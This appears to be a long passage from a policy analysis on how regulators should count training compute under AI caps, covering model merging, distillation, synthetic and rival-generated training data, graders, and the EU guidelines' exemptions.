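The European Commission's annex supports adding up the constituents' training compute. Paragraph 121 covers combining weights and "integrating pre-existing model weights", which clearly includes copying trained experts into a mixture. The paragraph has no exception for smaller constituents, so the ten-model mixture comes to 1e26 FLOP, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The annex doesn't mention ensembles, which don't obviously combine or integrate any weights.

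### Which error is worse under a cap

If only the largest parent's compute counts, a developer can combine any number of runs that each stay within the cap. Suppose the cap is 1e26 FLOP and a developer trains a base model with 5e25, then trains twenty experts from it with another 5e25 each. Each expert has a total of 1e26, so the assembled mixture would also count as 1e26, although training it took 1.05e27. The FlexOlmo results suggest that, at least for small models, much of that extra compute would be useful.

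Averages might seem safe to treat more leniently, given how little a single merge gains. The trouble is that a developer can merge repeatedly. Suppose ten copies of a model start from the same weights w, and each takes one plain gradient step of size η on its own batch of data. The average of the results is

w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀) / 10

where each g is the gradient from one batch. This is exactly the step that a single model would take on all ten batches together. Repeating it thousands of times is ordinary training spread over ten groups of chips, but a rule that counts only the largest parent would record a tenth of the compute. A developer could use 1e27 FLOP and declare 1e26. Longer gaps between merges may make the training less efficient, but there is no obvious gap length at which ten branches stop being one run.

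Counting the compute of every branch can rule out a merged model that may be only slightly better than a permitted one built from fewer branches. A base of 5e25 FLOP with nine branches of 1e25 each totals 1.4e26, which exceeds the cap. The developer could instead merge five branches, for a total of 1e26, and keep about 85% of the gain if the curve found by Wang, Gu and colleagues holds for branches that large. Ordinary specialists use much less compute, and nine of them at 1e23 FLOP each would add less than 2% to the base's total.

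A ban on averaging unrelated models does little harm because the results are usually poor. Summing the training compute of all parts restricts multimodal models more. A developer with a text model at 9.5e25 FLOP could not attach an image component trained with 1e25 FLOP, even if the text abilities stayed the same. The developer could still run the two as separate models that exchange finished outputs, with some loss of quality.

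A cap should therefore add up all the distinct compute behind any merged or assembled model, including mixtures. The lenient rule is easier to defend for a reporting threshold, because a regulator can still designate a model later.

The members of an ensemble should be counted separately, since a limit on training cannot sensibly forbid people from running two lawful models side by side. The law needs to define an ensemble narrowly, or developers will relabel mixture-of-experts models as ensembles. One workable test is whether the members exchange only their outputs and have never been trained to work together. FlexOlmo's experts would fail both parts of this test, so they would count as one model. A real ensemble could still outperform each of its members, and a legislature worried about that would need a rule on deployment.

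### Evidence that could change the rule

Experiments could settle much of this by measuring how large a single run would have to be to match the combined model. Call that amount E, the largest parent's total M, and the sum of all distinct compute S. The share of the smaller parents' compute that proved useful is then

(E − M) / (S − M)

A share near 0 favours counting only the largest parent's compute, and a share near 1 favours counting the sum. If M is 6e25, S is 1e26 and E is 7e25 FLOP, the share is 0.25. In the four-expert FlexOlmo test, the mixture beat a joint run with equal compute, which implies a share of at least 1 on those tasks. The weighted average of the same kind of specialists only matched the best one, so its share was about 0.

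When Erben and colleagues proposed their rule for mixtures, they saw no evidence that combining models in this way uses compute more efficiently. They added that regulators may need to count every constituent if developers exploit the rule. FlexOlmo now provides some such evidence, which is a reason to adopt the sum for thresholds too. Replacing the sum with a more lenient rule for caps would require consistently low shares in much larger models, on difficult individual tasks as well as broad averages. The tests would also have to include further training after the merge, because a combined model that scores poorly at first may still be a good starting point. The lenient rule should then apply only to a single merge of long-separated branches, because frequent averaging is a way to carry out one large run.

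## Students trained by a teacher model

A model can also learn from another model without containing any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Most current rules leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total, but experiments suggest that the student's gain is equivalent to some of that compute, though usually not all of it.

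### How distillation works

In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct next token at each position. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A teacher model instead supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose only three words could plausibly follow "She poured the coffee into a".

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
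|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| mug | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| glass | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the text continues with "mug", the ordinary loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and training makes "mug" more likely at the expense of both other words. Distillation compares the two whole distributions:

loss = −Σ teacher's probability × ln(student's probability)

Here the loss is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 1.20, or 1.02. It would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The difference of 0.12 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. From this one position, the student learns that "cup" is twice as likely as "mug", which would take many sentences to learn in ordinary training. Developers often mix the two losses. If the student receives only the words the teacher generated, without the probabilities, the method becomes ordinary training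 on synthetic data.

A student that learns only from other people's or models' text gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write an answer and the teacher score each token. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, give the usual score as

score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

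If the student gave a token it wrote a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is +1.10, and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher gives it 2%, the score is −2.30, and training makes it less likely.

The two methods leave different evidence for an auditor. A developer who has stored a teacher's probabilities can delete the teacher and train the student months later, but on-policy distillation requires running the teacher while the student trains.

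### The three costs

Someone has to train the teacher, run it, and train the student. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, estimate everything except the teacher's training as

6 × student parameters × training tokens
+ 2 × teacher parameters × training tokens
+ 2 × student parameters × tokens processed while the student writes

The last term is zero if the student does not generate its own training text. In an on-policy example, the teacher is model A from earlier, which has 500 billion parameters and was trained with 6e25 FLOP. The student has 50 billion parameters and trains on a trillion tokens that it generates itself.

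| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 5e10 × 1e12 | 3e23 |
| Running the teacher | 2 × 5e11 × 1e12 | 1e24 |
| The student's own writing | 2 × 5e10 × 1e12 | 1e23 |
| Total for the distillation run | | 1.4e24 |
| Training the teacher beforehand | 6 × 5e11 × 2e13 | 6e25 |

Running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as updating the student. On the same tokens, running the teacher takes more compute than updating the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters. But training the teacher took about 43 times as much compute as the whole distillation run, so whether to count that training matters far more than any detail of the formula.

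An auditor may still need to adjust the formula. It counts a token each time the student trains on it, so it overcounts the teacher's compute if the developer ran the teacher once and stored its probabilities. It also omits the compute for text that the teacher writes and the developer discards. Haffoudhi and colleagues, for example, generated ten answers per problem and filtered them for correctness, so they trained on only part of what the models wrote. A student that can already write usually starts from inherited weights, whose training compute counts separately.

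The EU guidelines are also slightly unclear about on-policy teachers, which produce scores instead of synthetic data. The guidelines' general rule probably covers scoring, but a cap should explicitly include it.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how much a teacher helps. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. Some runs paired one teacher with students of many sizes, others paired one student with many teachers, and a final set crossed ten teachers with five student sizes. The formula they fitted to the results predicts a student's loss to within about 1%.

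They then used the formula to compare distillation with ordinary training, keeping the student's size and the compute budget the same. The result depends on what the budget includes.

| Compute in the budget | Situation | Does distillation win? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | The teacher's outputs already exist, or very many students share the cost | Yes, up to a limit |
| Student's training and running the teacher | The teacher already exists | Yes, up to a limit |
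| Student's training and the teacher's training | A new teacher, with stored outputs | No |
| All three | A new teacher for one student | No |

The limit is a level of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond it, ordinary training is at least as good as training from a teacher, even when the teacher's compute is not counted. So the advantage depends on the teacher already existing or having other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students. Busbridge and colleagues point out that this is expected, since otherwise training through a second model would beat training directly on the data.

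This result bounds how much compute a teacher's training is worth to its student. Suppose a developer uses 1e25 FLOP to train a student and run its teacher, and the teacher's training took 6e25 FLOP. Below the limit, the student is better than an ordinary model of the same size trained with 1e25 FLOP but worse than one trained with 7e25 FLOP, so the teacher's training was worth more than zero but less than 6e25 FLOP. Above the limit, the teacher's training may have been worth zero FLOP to the student.

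Full counting would remove the advantage of already having a teacher. Under a 1e26 FLOP cap, the developer of the 6e25 FLOP teacher could use at most 4e25 FLOP on a distilled student, including the compute for running the teacher, but could use the whole 1e26 on an ordinary model. A developer who wanted the strongest legal model would probably choose ordinary training. Small students would remain legal in most cases. The student in the earlier example adds only 1.4e24 FLOP to its teacher's total, so the cap would leave ample compute for its own pretraining. The rule would start to constrain small students with a teacher at 9.9e25 FLOP, which leaves just 1e24 for each student. Companies that wanted a family of small models would have to train their teacher well below the cap.

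A cap on capability should assign each student the same amount of inherited compute however many students the teacher has, because a student learns just as much from the teacher whether or not others exist. If the teacher's compute were divided among its students, ten students of a teacher trained with 6e25 FLOP would each inherit 6e24, and a developer could lower that figure by training a few more worthless students. A cap meant to slow progress should count the teacher's compute once in the company's total.

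Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with equal loss teach equally well, even if one took three times as much compute to train. A better teacher can produce a worse student if the difference in ability between them is too large, an effect known as the capacity gap. A teacher's training compute is therefore an even rougher proxy for what it passes on than for what it can do itself.

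The best division of the compute budget also changes with scale. For students below about 3 billion parameters and a total budget of around 1e21 FLOP, most of the compute should go to training the teacher, so a rule that exempts this stage would leave most of the project's compute uncounted. At 1e25 FLOP, the optimal split under the formula puts nearly all the compute into training these smaller students and running the teacher. For students above about 10 billion parameters at that budget, the optimal split is equal among training the teacher, running it, and training the student. The 1e25 FLOP figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments.

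A more basic limitation is that the study measures how well students predict web text. A teacher that learned to reason through reinforcement learning may pass on skills that are rare in such text, and ordinary training on the same data might not match them with any realistic amount of compute. The finding that distillation does worse than ordinary training when all of the teacher's training compute is counted may not hold for those skills.

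### What newer measurements include

*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measures the energy that whole distillation pipelines use. Lambert and Luccioni used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model as the teacher and fine-tuned students of three sizes, with and without it. For distillation, they ran the teacher once and stored its 100 highest-scoring candidates for each token. In the table, quality is a student's score as a share of the teacher's, averaged over five benchmarks.

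| | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, kWh | 7.0 | 19.5 | 34.6 |
| Distillation, kWh | 16.9 | 28.4 | 42.5 |
| Running the teacher, kWh (included above) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Quality, ordinary | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Quality, distilled | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Including the teacher's 11 kWh, the smallest distilled student took 2.4 times as much energy as its ordinary counterpart and was barely better. The larger distilled students also took more energy than their counterparts and were clearly worse. Distilled students finished training slightly sooner, which saved 1.1 kWh at the smallest size and 3.1 kWh at the largest. At those savings, about ten small students or four large ones would have to share the teacher's stored outputs for distillation to break even on energy, ignoring the lower quality of the larger students.

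Lambert and Luccioni call their accounting end-to-end, but it excludes the energy used to train the teacher. This makes sense when deciding whether to use an existing teacher, because that energy has already been used. A lineage total would also need to include the teacher's training compute. An auditor also cannot convert the energy figures directly into FLOP. On the same tokens, running a 32-billion-parameter teacher takes more than ten times as many operations as training a 1-billion-parameter student, yet the measured energy was only about twice as high.

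The study by Ma, Liu and colleagues has a similar gap. They used reinforcement learning to prepare a 4-billion-parameter teacher to continue a student's unfinished answers, then distilled it into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student averaged 47.7% on eight mathematics benchmarks after 16.4 GPU-hours, compared with 45.4% after 18.8 GPU-hours for the best rival method. An appendix explains that these hours exclude the teacher's preparation. The comparison is still reasonable because the rival's teacher had also gone through reinforcement learning, but 16.4 hours is far too low as a measure of the project's compute. The teacher wrote about 33,000 continuations during preparation, while the chosen student had trained on only about 4,600 problems. Unless the continuations were very short, preparing the teacher probably took more compute than training the student.

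Using more compute to train a teacher does not always improve its student. Ma, Liu and colleagues also trained a teacher to solve problems from the beginning, which raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 61.6%. With standard on-policy distillation, its student scored 39.4%, slightly below the 40.0% of a student taught by the original model. The teacher trained on students' unfinished work was slightly less accurate, at 60.2%, but its student scored 41.3%.

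Haffoudhi and colleagues saw something similar on the narrow task of matching names in a text to entries in a database. A 31-billion-parameter teacher was about three points more accurate than their usual one and took roughly eight times as much compute per token to run, but its students were slightly worse. Distillation from the usual teacher raised a small model's score from 68.3% to 83.7%, close to the teacher's 84.9%, and used 2.9e18 FLOP. That figure includes running the teacher but excludes training it and pretraining the small model.

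### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their example of the distillation loophole, but DeepSeek's own papers support only part of their account. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which cost $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Pretraining used about 3.3e24 FLOP, based on 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the report, the price covers only the official training, not earlier research and experiments.

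The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" doesn't list teacher models among the exclusions from its training-compute total, but V3 had several. An internal DeepSeek-R1 model generated answers to reasoning problems, which were accurate but often too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore trained an expert model for each domain on a mixture of R1's answers and ordinary ones, and these experts generated the examples for V3. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, generated the examples for tasks such as role-play, and people checked them. DeepSeek calls the transfer from R1 distillation, although V3 learned from generated text rather than from a teacher's output probabilities.

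Casper and colleagues are right that the price leaves out R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800 chips ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a preliminary version, and about 80 hours to train R1. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, far more than the 5,000 in V3's budget for post-training.

But those hours would have cost only about $295,000 at the same price. Adding them raises V3's figure by 5%, to $5.87 million, which gives little support to the claim that the project cost far more than it appeared to. Preparatory experiments on a smaller model and the domain experts would also add some cost.

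The 5% also assumes that the internal teacher started from V3's base model (the version before post-training), as the released R1 did. If so, that base model is an ancestor of both R1 and the finished V3, so its compute counts once and R1 adds only its own training. If the teacher started from a different base model, the total also omits that model's pretraining. DeepSeek's papers give the hours for the released R1, which may not be the exact model that taught V3.

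The effect of V3's teachers is also hard to isolate. V3 scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the best of the other models in DeepSeek's comparison scored 23.3%. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report credits distillation, but the models also differed in their pretraining. If distillation explains most of the lead, V3 is a better example of a student gaining a lot from a modest amount of teacher training than of a large amount of compute going uncounted.

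Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of R1's compute, but by DeepSeek's figures it was about 5% of chip-hours. Although chip-hours and FLOP need not match exactly, a 15% cut-off might well have excluded the training that turned V3's base model into R1.

### Teachers that nobody releases

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, before it released R1. A developer could keep a teacher private permanently and sell only its students. Laws whose duties begin when a model reaches the market may then never apply to the teacher, even though its abilities reach the public through the students.

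A cap should therefore apply to training, whether or not the developer releases the model. This would make a private teacher above the cap illegal, but a teacher trained with 9e25 FLOP would still be legal under a 1e26 cap, and its students' totals would be wrong if nobody recorded its compute. If the developer has deleted the teacher and kept only its stored probabilities, an inspector can't count its parameters to make a high estimate. The law could require developers to keep the teacher's lineage total with any stored outputs, and treat a teacher without a record as having used the entire cap. This is stricter than the fallback for open weights of unknown origin, but a developer that trained the teacher itself has no good excuse for losing the figure.

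Teachers owned by another company are harder to account for because the student's developer may be unable to find out their training compute. The seller could supply a certified total without revealing how it trained the model. Otherwise, the rule must either accept a low estimate, which weakens the cap, or presume a total high enough to effectively ban the purchase.

### Earlier versions and several teachers

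A model's teacher can be an earlier version of the same model. Haffoudhi and colleagues describe self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student itself with access to extra information, such as a worked solution. If the model was trained with 8e25 FLOP and the new round takes 1e24, its total should be 8.1e25. Adding the teacher as a separate ancestor would count the original 8e25 twice, and the resulting total of 1.61e26 would put the update over a 1e26 cap.

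The result is very different if the developer starts the new version from random weights and uses the old one only as a teacher. Suppose the new version takes 9e25 FLOP, including the compute used to run the teacher. A rule that ignores teachers gives it a total of 9e25, while full counting gives 1.7e26. Under the first rule, a developer near the cap could remove a family's accumulated compute from the total with each new generation. Results from Busbridge and colleagues suggest that the teacher would help less when the developer uses a lot of compute for the new training, because training without a teacher eventually does as well. Skills acquired through reinforcement learning might be more valuable to carry over.

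In the study by Ma, Liu and colleagues, the prepared teacher learned from text written by the original student and then taught a copy of that student. The finished student therefore descends from the original through both its weights and its teacher, but the original's compute should count only once.

The same goes for a base model that several teachers share. The compute used to run the teachers, however, adds up, since each forward pass is new work. A teacher that scores only the text in its own field uses an amount of compute that depends on that share of the tokens, while three teachers that all score everything require three full passes. A teacher should also count regardless of its role. In one test, Ma, Liu and colleagues used one teacher to write parts of the student's answers and another to score them. Using the prepared teacher only for writing raised the student's accuracy from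 45.4% to 46.7%, and using it for scoring as well raised it to 47.7%.

### Students that surpass their teachers

Busbridge and colleagues found that some students achieved a lower loss than their teachers. In experiments by Haffoudhi and colleagues, students trained only by distillation levelled off near the teacher's accuracy. A student that then went through reinforcement learning, using 100 labelled examples from each test domain, scored 85.9%, about a point above its teacher. That difference is roughly the margin of error, and the teacher had not trained on those examples, but the result shows how a student can start further training from its teacher's level.

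A legislature might count a student's total as the larger of its teacher's total and its own compute, on the theory that a copy can't be better than the original. A student that takes 2e25 FLOP and learns from a teacher trained with 9e25 would then count as 9e25. After ten generations of such students, each taught by the one before, the count would still be 9e25, although the lineage had used 2.9e26. Each generation could also add capabilities of its own through new data or reinforcement learning. Adding the student's compute to the teacher's would instead put the first student at 1.1e26, already over a 1e26 cap.

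A teacher can also be much weaker than its student. Full counting handles this case well because a small teacher adds little compute to the total. To exempt weaker teachers, a legislature would need a test of relative ability, and a developer could choose a benchmark on which its teacher looked weak.

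## Models trained on data that other models produced

A model can also be trained on text that another model wrote, without access to that model's output probabilities. Companies can store, sell, filter and reuse the text for years, or mix it with human writing, and whoever finally trains on it may not know that a model wrote it. Much of what people now call distillation is this kind of training. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't reveal the information needed for distillation in the strict sense, so their customers can only train on the outputs.

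Behind such a dataset lies the compute that trained the producer and the compute that ran it. The text itself reveals neither amount.

### Samples that nobody trains on

Developers often generate several answers to each question and train only on the best. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the EU guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100. The compute counted for generation can therefore depend more on how selective the developer is than on the size of the dataset. The table shows this for a trillion tokens from model A, which has 500 billion parameters.

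| Share of samples kept | Tokens generated | Generation compute, discards included |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 trillion | 1e24 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 trillion | 1e25 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 trillion | 1e26 |

A rule that counted only the kept samples would record 1e24 FLOP in every row. In the last row, the full count reaches a 1e26 cap before the new model starts training.

Erben and colleagues treat this variation as a reason not to count generation, since the same training example might have taken very different amounts of compute to produce. For a cap meant to limit capability, the variation is a better reason to count the compute spent on discarded outputs, because selection can make a dataset much better than its producer's usual output. If a model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. A new model can then train on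 a correct answer that the first model would rarely give.

The guidelines also exempt experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded", which is hard to reconcile with this rule. Suppose a developer tries ten sets of instructions, generates a batch of ten samples with each, and keeps the best batch. The other 90 samples could be classed as discarded data or as nine failed experiments. The European Commission limits the exemption to compute that helps only through what humans learn from it, so the exemption should not apply when a program picks the best batch. It is unclear whether it applies when a researcher does. A cap could avoid the question by counting every batch generated for the same training set, whether a person or a program chose among them.

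Buyers of data may not know how many samples the seller rejected. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the April draft discussed earlier, acknowledged this and asked buyers to document how they estimated the number. A low estimate could leave a lot of compute uncounted under a cap. The law could instead presume a high rejection rate, such as 99 in 100, unless the seller certifies a lower one.

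Microsoft wanted the whole requirement removed, arguing in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* that an entire synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training data, and that isolating the compute behind the part that does is technically infeasible. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry in June 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). The Commission's final guidelines, published the next month, kept the requirement for private data.

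Counting the compute used to generate all the data avoids having to isolate the useful part, but it can overcount. If a company uses 1e25 FLOP to generate a general library of synthetic text and a new model trains on a random 5% of it, 5e23 FLOP is a fair figure. If the developer chose the best 5%, the other 95% was part of the selection, so the full 1e25 FLOP should count.

### Graders and reward models

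The compute needed to pick the best samples depends on the task. For a mathematics problem, a short program can compare the final answer with the known one, using almost no compute. For an essay, the grader is often another model that has to read every candidate, so a grader as large as the generator roughly doubles the compute. In the last row of the table, grading would add another 1e26 FLOP.

The guidelines exempt the training of reward models but don't mention the compute used to run them. That compute probably falls under the general rule, which covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. But a provider could argue that grading data isn't the same as generating it, so a cap should mention this compute explicitly.

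Erben and colleagues use Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, as a real example. Its developers applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. They collected prompts, had both the model and a pool of outside models answer them, and had a strong model such as GPT-4o score the answers. They then paired the answers based on their scores. Before the final training, a frozen copy of the model calculated the probability of each answer as a baseline.

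Erben and colleagues would count only the final training and the frozen copy's calculations, because the prompts, answers and scores could serve other models equally well. That comes to 8 × 405 billion parameters × 150 million tokens, or about 5e20 FLOP. The model's earlier training took 4e25 FLOP, about 80,000 times as much. The preference training raised its average score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, which again shows that a small amount of counted compute can improve a model when other models have prepared the training data.

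The larger issue is that a grader can act as a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores each token, which is very close to what a reward model does. A cap that counted the training of teachers but exempted reward models would give developers a reason to relabel teachers as reward models. A company can also use a rival's model as a grader. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that it functioned as a reward model for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way need not see any text the grader wrote, but it still learns which answers the grader scores highly.

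A cap should therefore give graders with trained parameters the same weight as teachers. This would rarely burden a developer who builds a reward model from its own base model, because the base is already in the lineage. If the base took 6e25 FLOP and the reward model another 1e23, the grader adds only the 1e23.

### One dataset, many producers

UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers built with 17 models, is a useful test for rules that trace data to its producers. Suppose a similar dataset contains 150 million tokens and each producer has a generous 500 billion active parameters. If the developers discarded nothing, generating the dataset took 2 × 5e11 × 1.5e8, or 1.5e20 FLOP. If the 17 producers took an average of 5e24 FLOP each to train and share no ancestors, their training adds up to 8.5e25 FLOP. The dataset would therefore use most of a 1e26 cap if the rule includes the producers'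 training, and almost none of it otherwise. For UltraFeedback itself, nobody outside the companies concerned can calculate the producers' total training compute.

Disclosure would not be enough to divide the credit because, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is very hard to measure how much each outside model's training improved the data. One could retrain the new model without one producer's answers and compare the scores, but the result would depend on which other producers remained. Even if the comparison showed a clear difference, such as two points on a benchmark, there is no agreed way to convert it into FLOP.

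Preference data is a further complication because training uses both the better and the worse answer in each pair. A weak model can be useful by supplying the worse answers, though these pass on little of whatever it does well. Counting producers in proportion to the tokens they wrote would credit the weak model as much as the strong one, and would leave out a grader that judged every pair but wrote nothing.

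If ten models train on a dataset that took 1e25 FLOP to generate, a cap meant to limit capability should count the full 1e25 toward each model's total, for the same reason that a student model's total shouldn't shrink when its teacher is used to train more students. Within one lineage, though, the dataset is a single node in the ancestry graph. If model B trains on it and model C starts from B's weights and trains on it again, C's total includes both rounds of training but the generation compute only once.

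### Models that train on their own output

When a model generates its own training data, its training is already in the lineage, so the only question is whether to count the compute used to generate the data. That compute can be most of the total. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, learned to imitate the results of a search that took about 5.4e13 FLOP per move, compared with 1e11 for the training.

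Erben and colleagues count the search because its results mainly suit that network, but the results would still have some value for a different one, which leaves a gap. Suppose a developer uses 1e26 FLOP on a program of this kind, stores every position with the search's suggestions, and trains a new network on them from random weights. The new network's own training would take about 1.8e23 FLOP, and that would be its whole total if the stored positions count as a reusable dataset. The new network might not play as well as the original, since many positions would come from early, weak play, but the developer could keep only the later ones.

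Reinforcement learning for language models has the same structure, since the model trains on its own graded attempts. By the usual formulas, generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. If the developer trains on every token, generation is a quarter of the total compute. It exceeds half only when the model generates more than three tokens for each one it trains on, which can happen when the developer drops attempts that carry no useful signal.

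Lambert describes generation as using most of the compute in reinforcement learning. This may partly reflect chip time rather than FLOP, because chips usually run well below their peak speed when a model generates tokens one at a time. An auditor who starts from chip-hours should therefore use the measured efficiency of each stage, because applying the training stage's efficiency to generation would overstate the FLOP.

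The EU guidelines count the compute a model uses to write attempts during reinforcement learning because the attempts are private synthetic data. The study by Erben and colleagues also counts it, but because the attempts depend on the model's current state. The two approaches differ when a developer saves the attempts for a later model. Suppose a model uses 2e25 FLOP to write attempts, and the developer then trains a successor from random weights on the correct ones. Under the guidelines, the successor's total includes all 2e25 FLOP, even the compute spent on failed attempts. Under the study's approach, the stored answers are a reusable dataset and add nothing. A cap should follow the guidelines here, because otherwise each generation could pass its most compute-intensive training data to the next without adding to the next model's total.

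### Public data

The exemption for public synthetic data addresses a real problem. Developers who download a large part of the web cannot tell which chatbot wrote which text, so if they were required to count this data, they would have to make up a figure.

For ordinary web text, the exemption also leaves out little generation compute. Suppose models with 100 billion active parameters wrote a tenth of a 20-trillion-token crawl. Generating those 2 trillion tokens would have taken 2 × 1e11 × 2e12, or 4e23 FLOP, which is 0.4% of a 1e26 cap. People who post machine-written text sometimes choose the best of several drafts, which adds to this total, but the average web page was not chosen from hundreds of candidates.

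Datasets that a developer makes for training are different. In the earlier example, model A used 1e26 FLOP to write 100 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept one trillion. If the developer posts the kept tokens online, the entire 1e26 FLOP seems to drop out of the count. That includes the compute spent on the rejected text, because the guidelines tell providers to include discarded samples only when the data is not publicly accessible. The annex does not specify how long the data must stay online or how easy it must be to find.

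Developers have some commercial reason not to do this, since publishing gives competitors the same data. But a developer near a cap might accept that, especially if the data suits its own model best. Two developers could also publish for each other's benefit.

The Commission's reason for the exemption, that synthetic data is hard to recognise, doesn't apply to a developer that made the data itself. A better rule would count generation compute whenever the developer generated, bought or commissioned the data, even if the data later became public, and would still exempt text that strangers had published. An inspector could then start from the developer's own records of running models and paying suppliers. Exempting only text of unknown origin would work less well. Anyone using a labelled synthetic dataset would have to count its generation compute, so publishers would have a reason to remove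 the labels, which would make tracing harder for everyone.

This would also address a concern of Erben and colleagues, who warn against treating companies that generate data themselves differently from companies that buy it. It would not catch the two cooperating developers unless the law treated them as one developer or counted recently published datasets for a period.

Anyone copying the Commission's wording should first check that it is current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update from July, lists new guidance on general-purpose models among recent changes.

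### Data taken from a rival's model

A developer can also generate training data by querying another company's model, with or without permission. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an openly documented model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers ten times that amount very reasonable. The data could therefore have meaningfully improved the two companies' post-training. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much.

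The compute needed to write all this text is tiny beside a frontier training run. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, 400 billion tokens take

2 × 1e11 × 4e11 = 8e22 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of one percent of a 1e26 cap. The parameter count is only an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't publish one, but it hardly affects the conclusion. Even a model with 5 trillion active parameters would need only 4e24 FLOP. A regulator can therefore assume a producer is very large when its real size is secret, and this will rarely harm an honest buyer. But if only generation is counted, this link adds almost nothing to the total counted against the cap. If training the producer took 6e25 FLOP, it used 750 times as much compute as generating the 400 billion tokens.

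The NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through intermediaries that concealed who was asking. They also allege that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

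China's commerce ministry called the US distillation claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation as a neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

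The advisory is weak evidence about how much capability the data carried, because the agencies list models and subjects but don't measure what the student models gained. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation. That figure comes from the DeepSeek-V3 report of December 2024, but most of the models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled came out later, including GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Those later models may have helped later versions of V3 and R1, but they can't have contributed to the training that the $5.6 million covered.

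Lambert doubts that copied data is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. Adding another model's outputs to a training pipeline is difficult, and researchers have seen many cases in which data from a particular teacher model unexpectedly made the student model worse. Reinforcement learning also requires attempts generated by the model being trained, which another model can't supply. Copying would still matter for a compute cap, because Lambert describes querying someone else's model as a shortcut to more compute for a developer who can't get enough chips.

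The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If companies follow this advice, the same number of tokens could be much less useful to one buyer than to another, and neither the buyer nor an auditor would easily know.

### What data alone can transmit

Some results suggest that models can learn a great deal from text that other models wrote. High-quality synthetic data raised the school mathematics score of the 1.3-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier to 68% after a little further training. Similar training brought a model with only 125 million parameters to 63%. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on the same test. But the gain was narrow, and small models still appear to lack the flexible reasoning across subjects that larger ones have.

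A student model can also outperform the model that generated its training data. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Sonnet's other training, so the case doesn't show how many FLOP of training the data was equivalent to.

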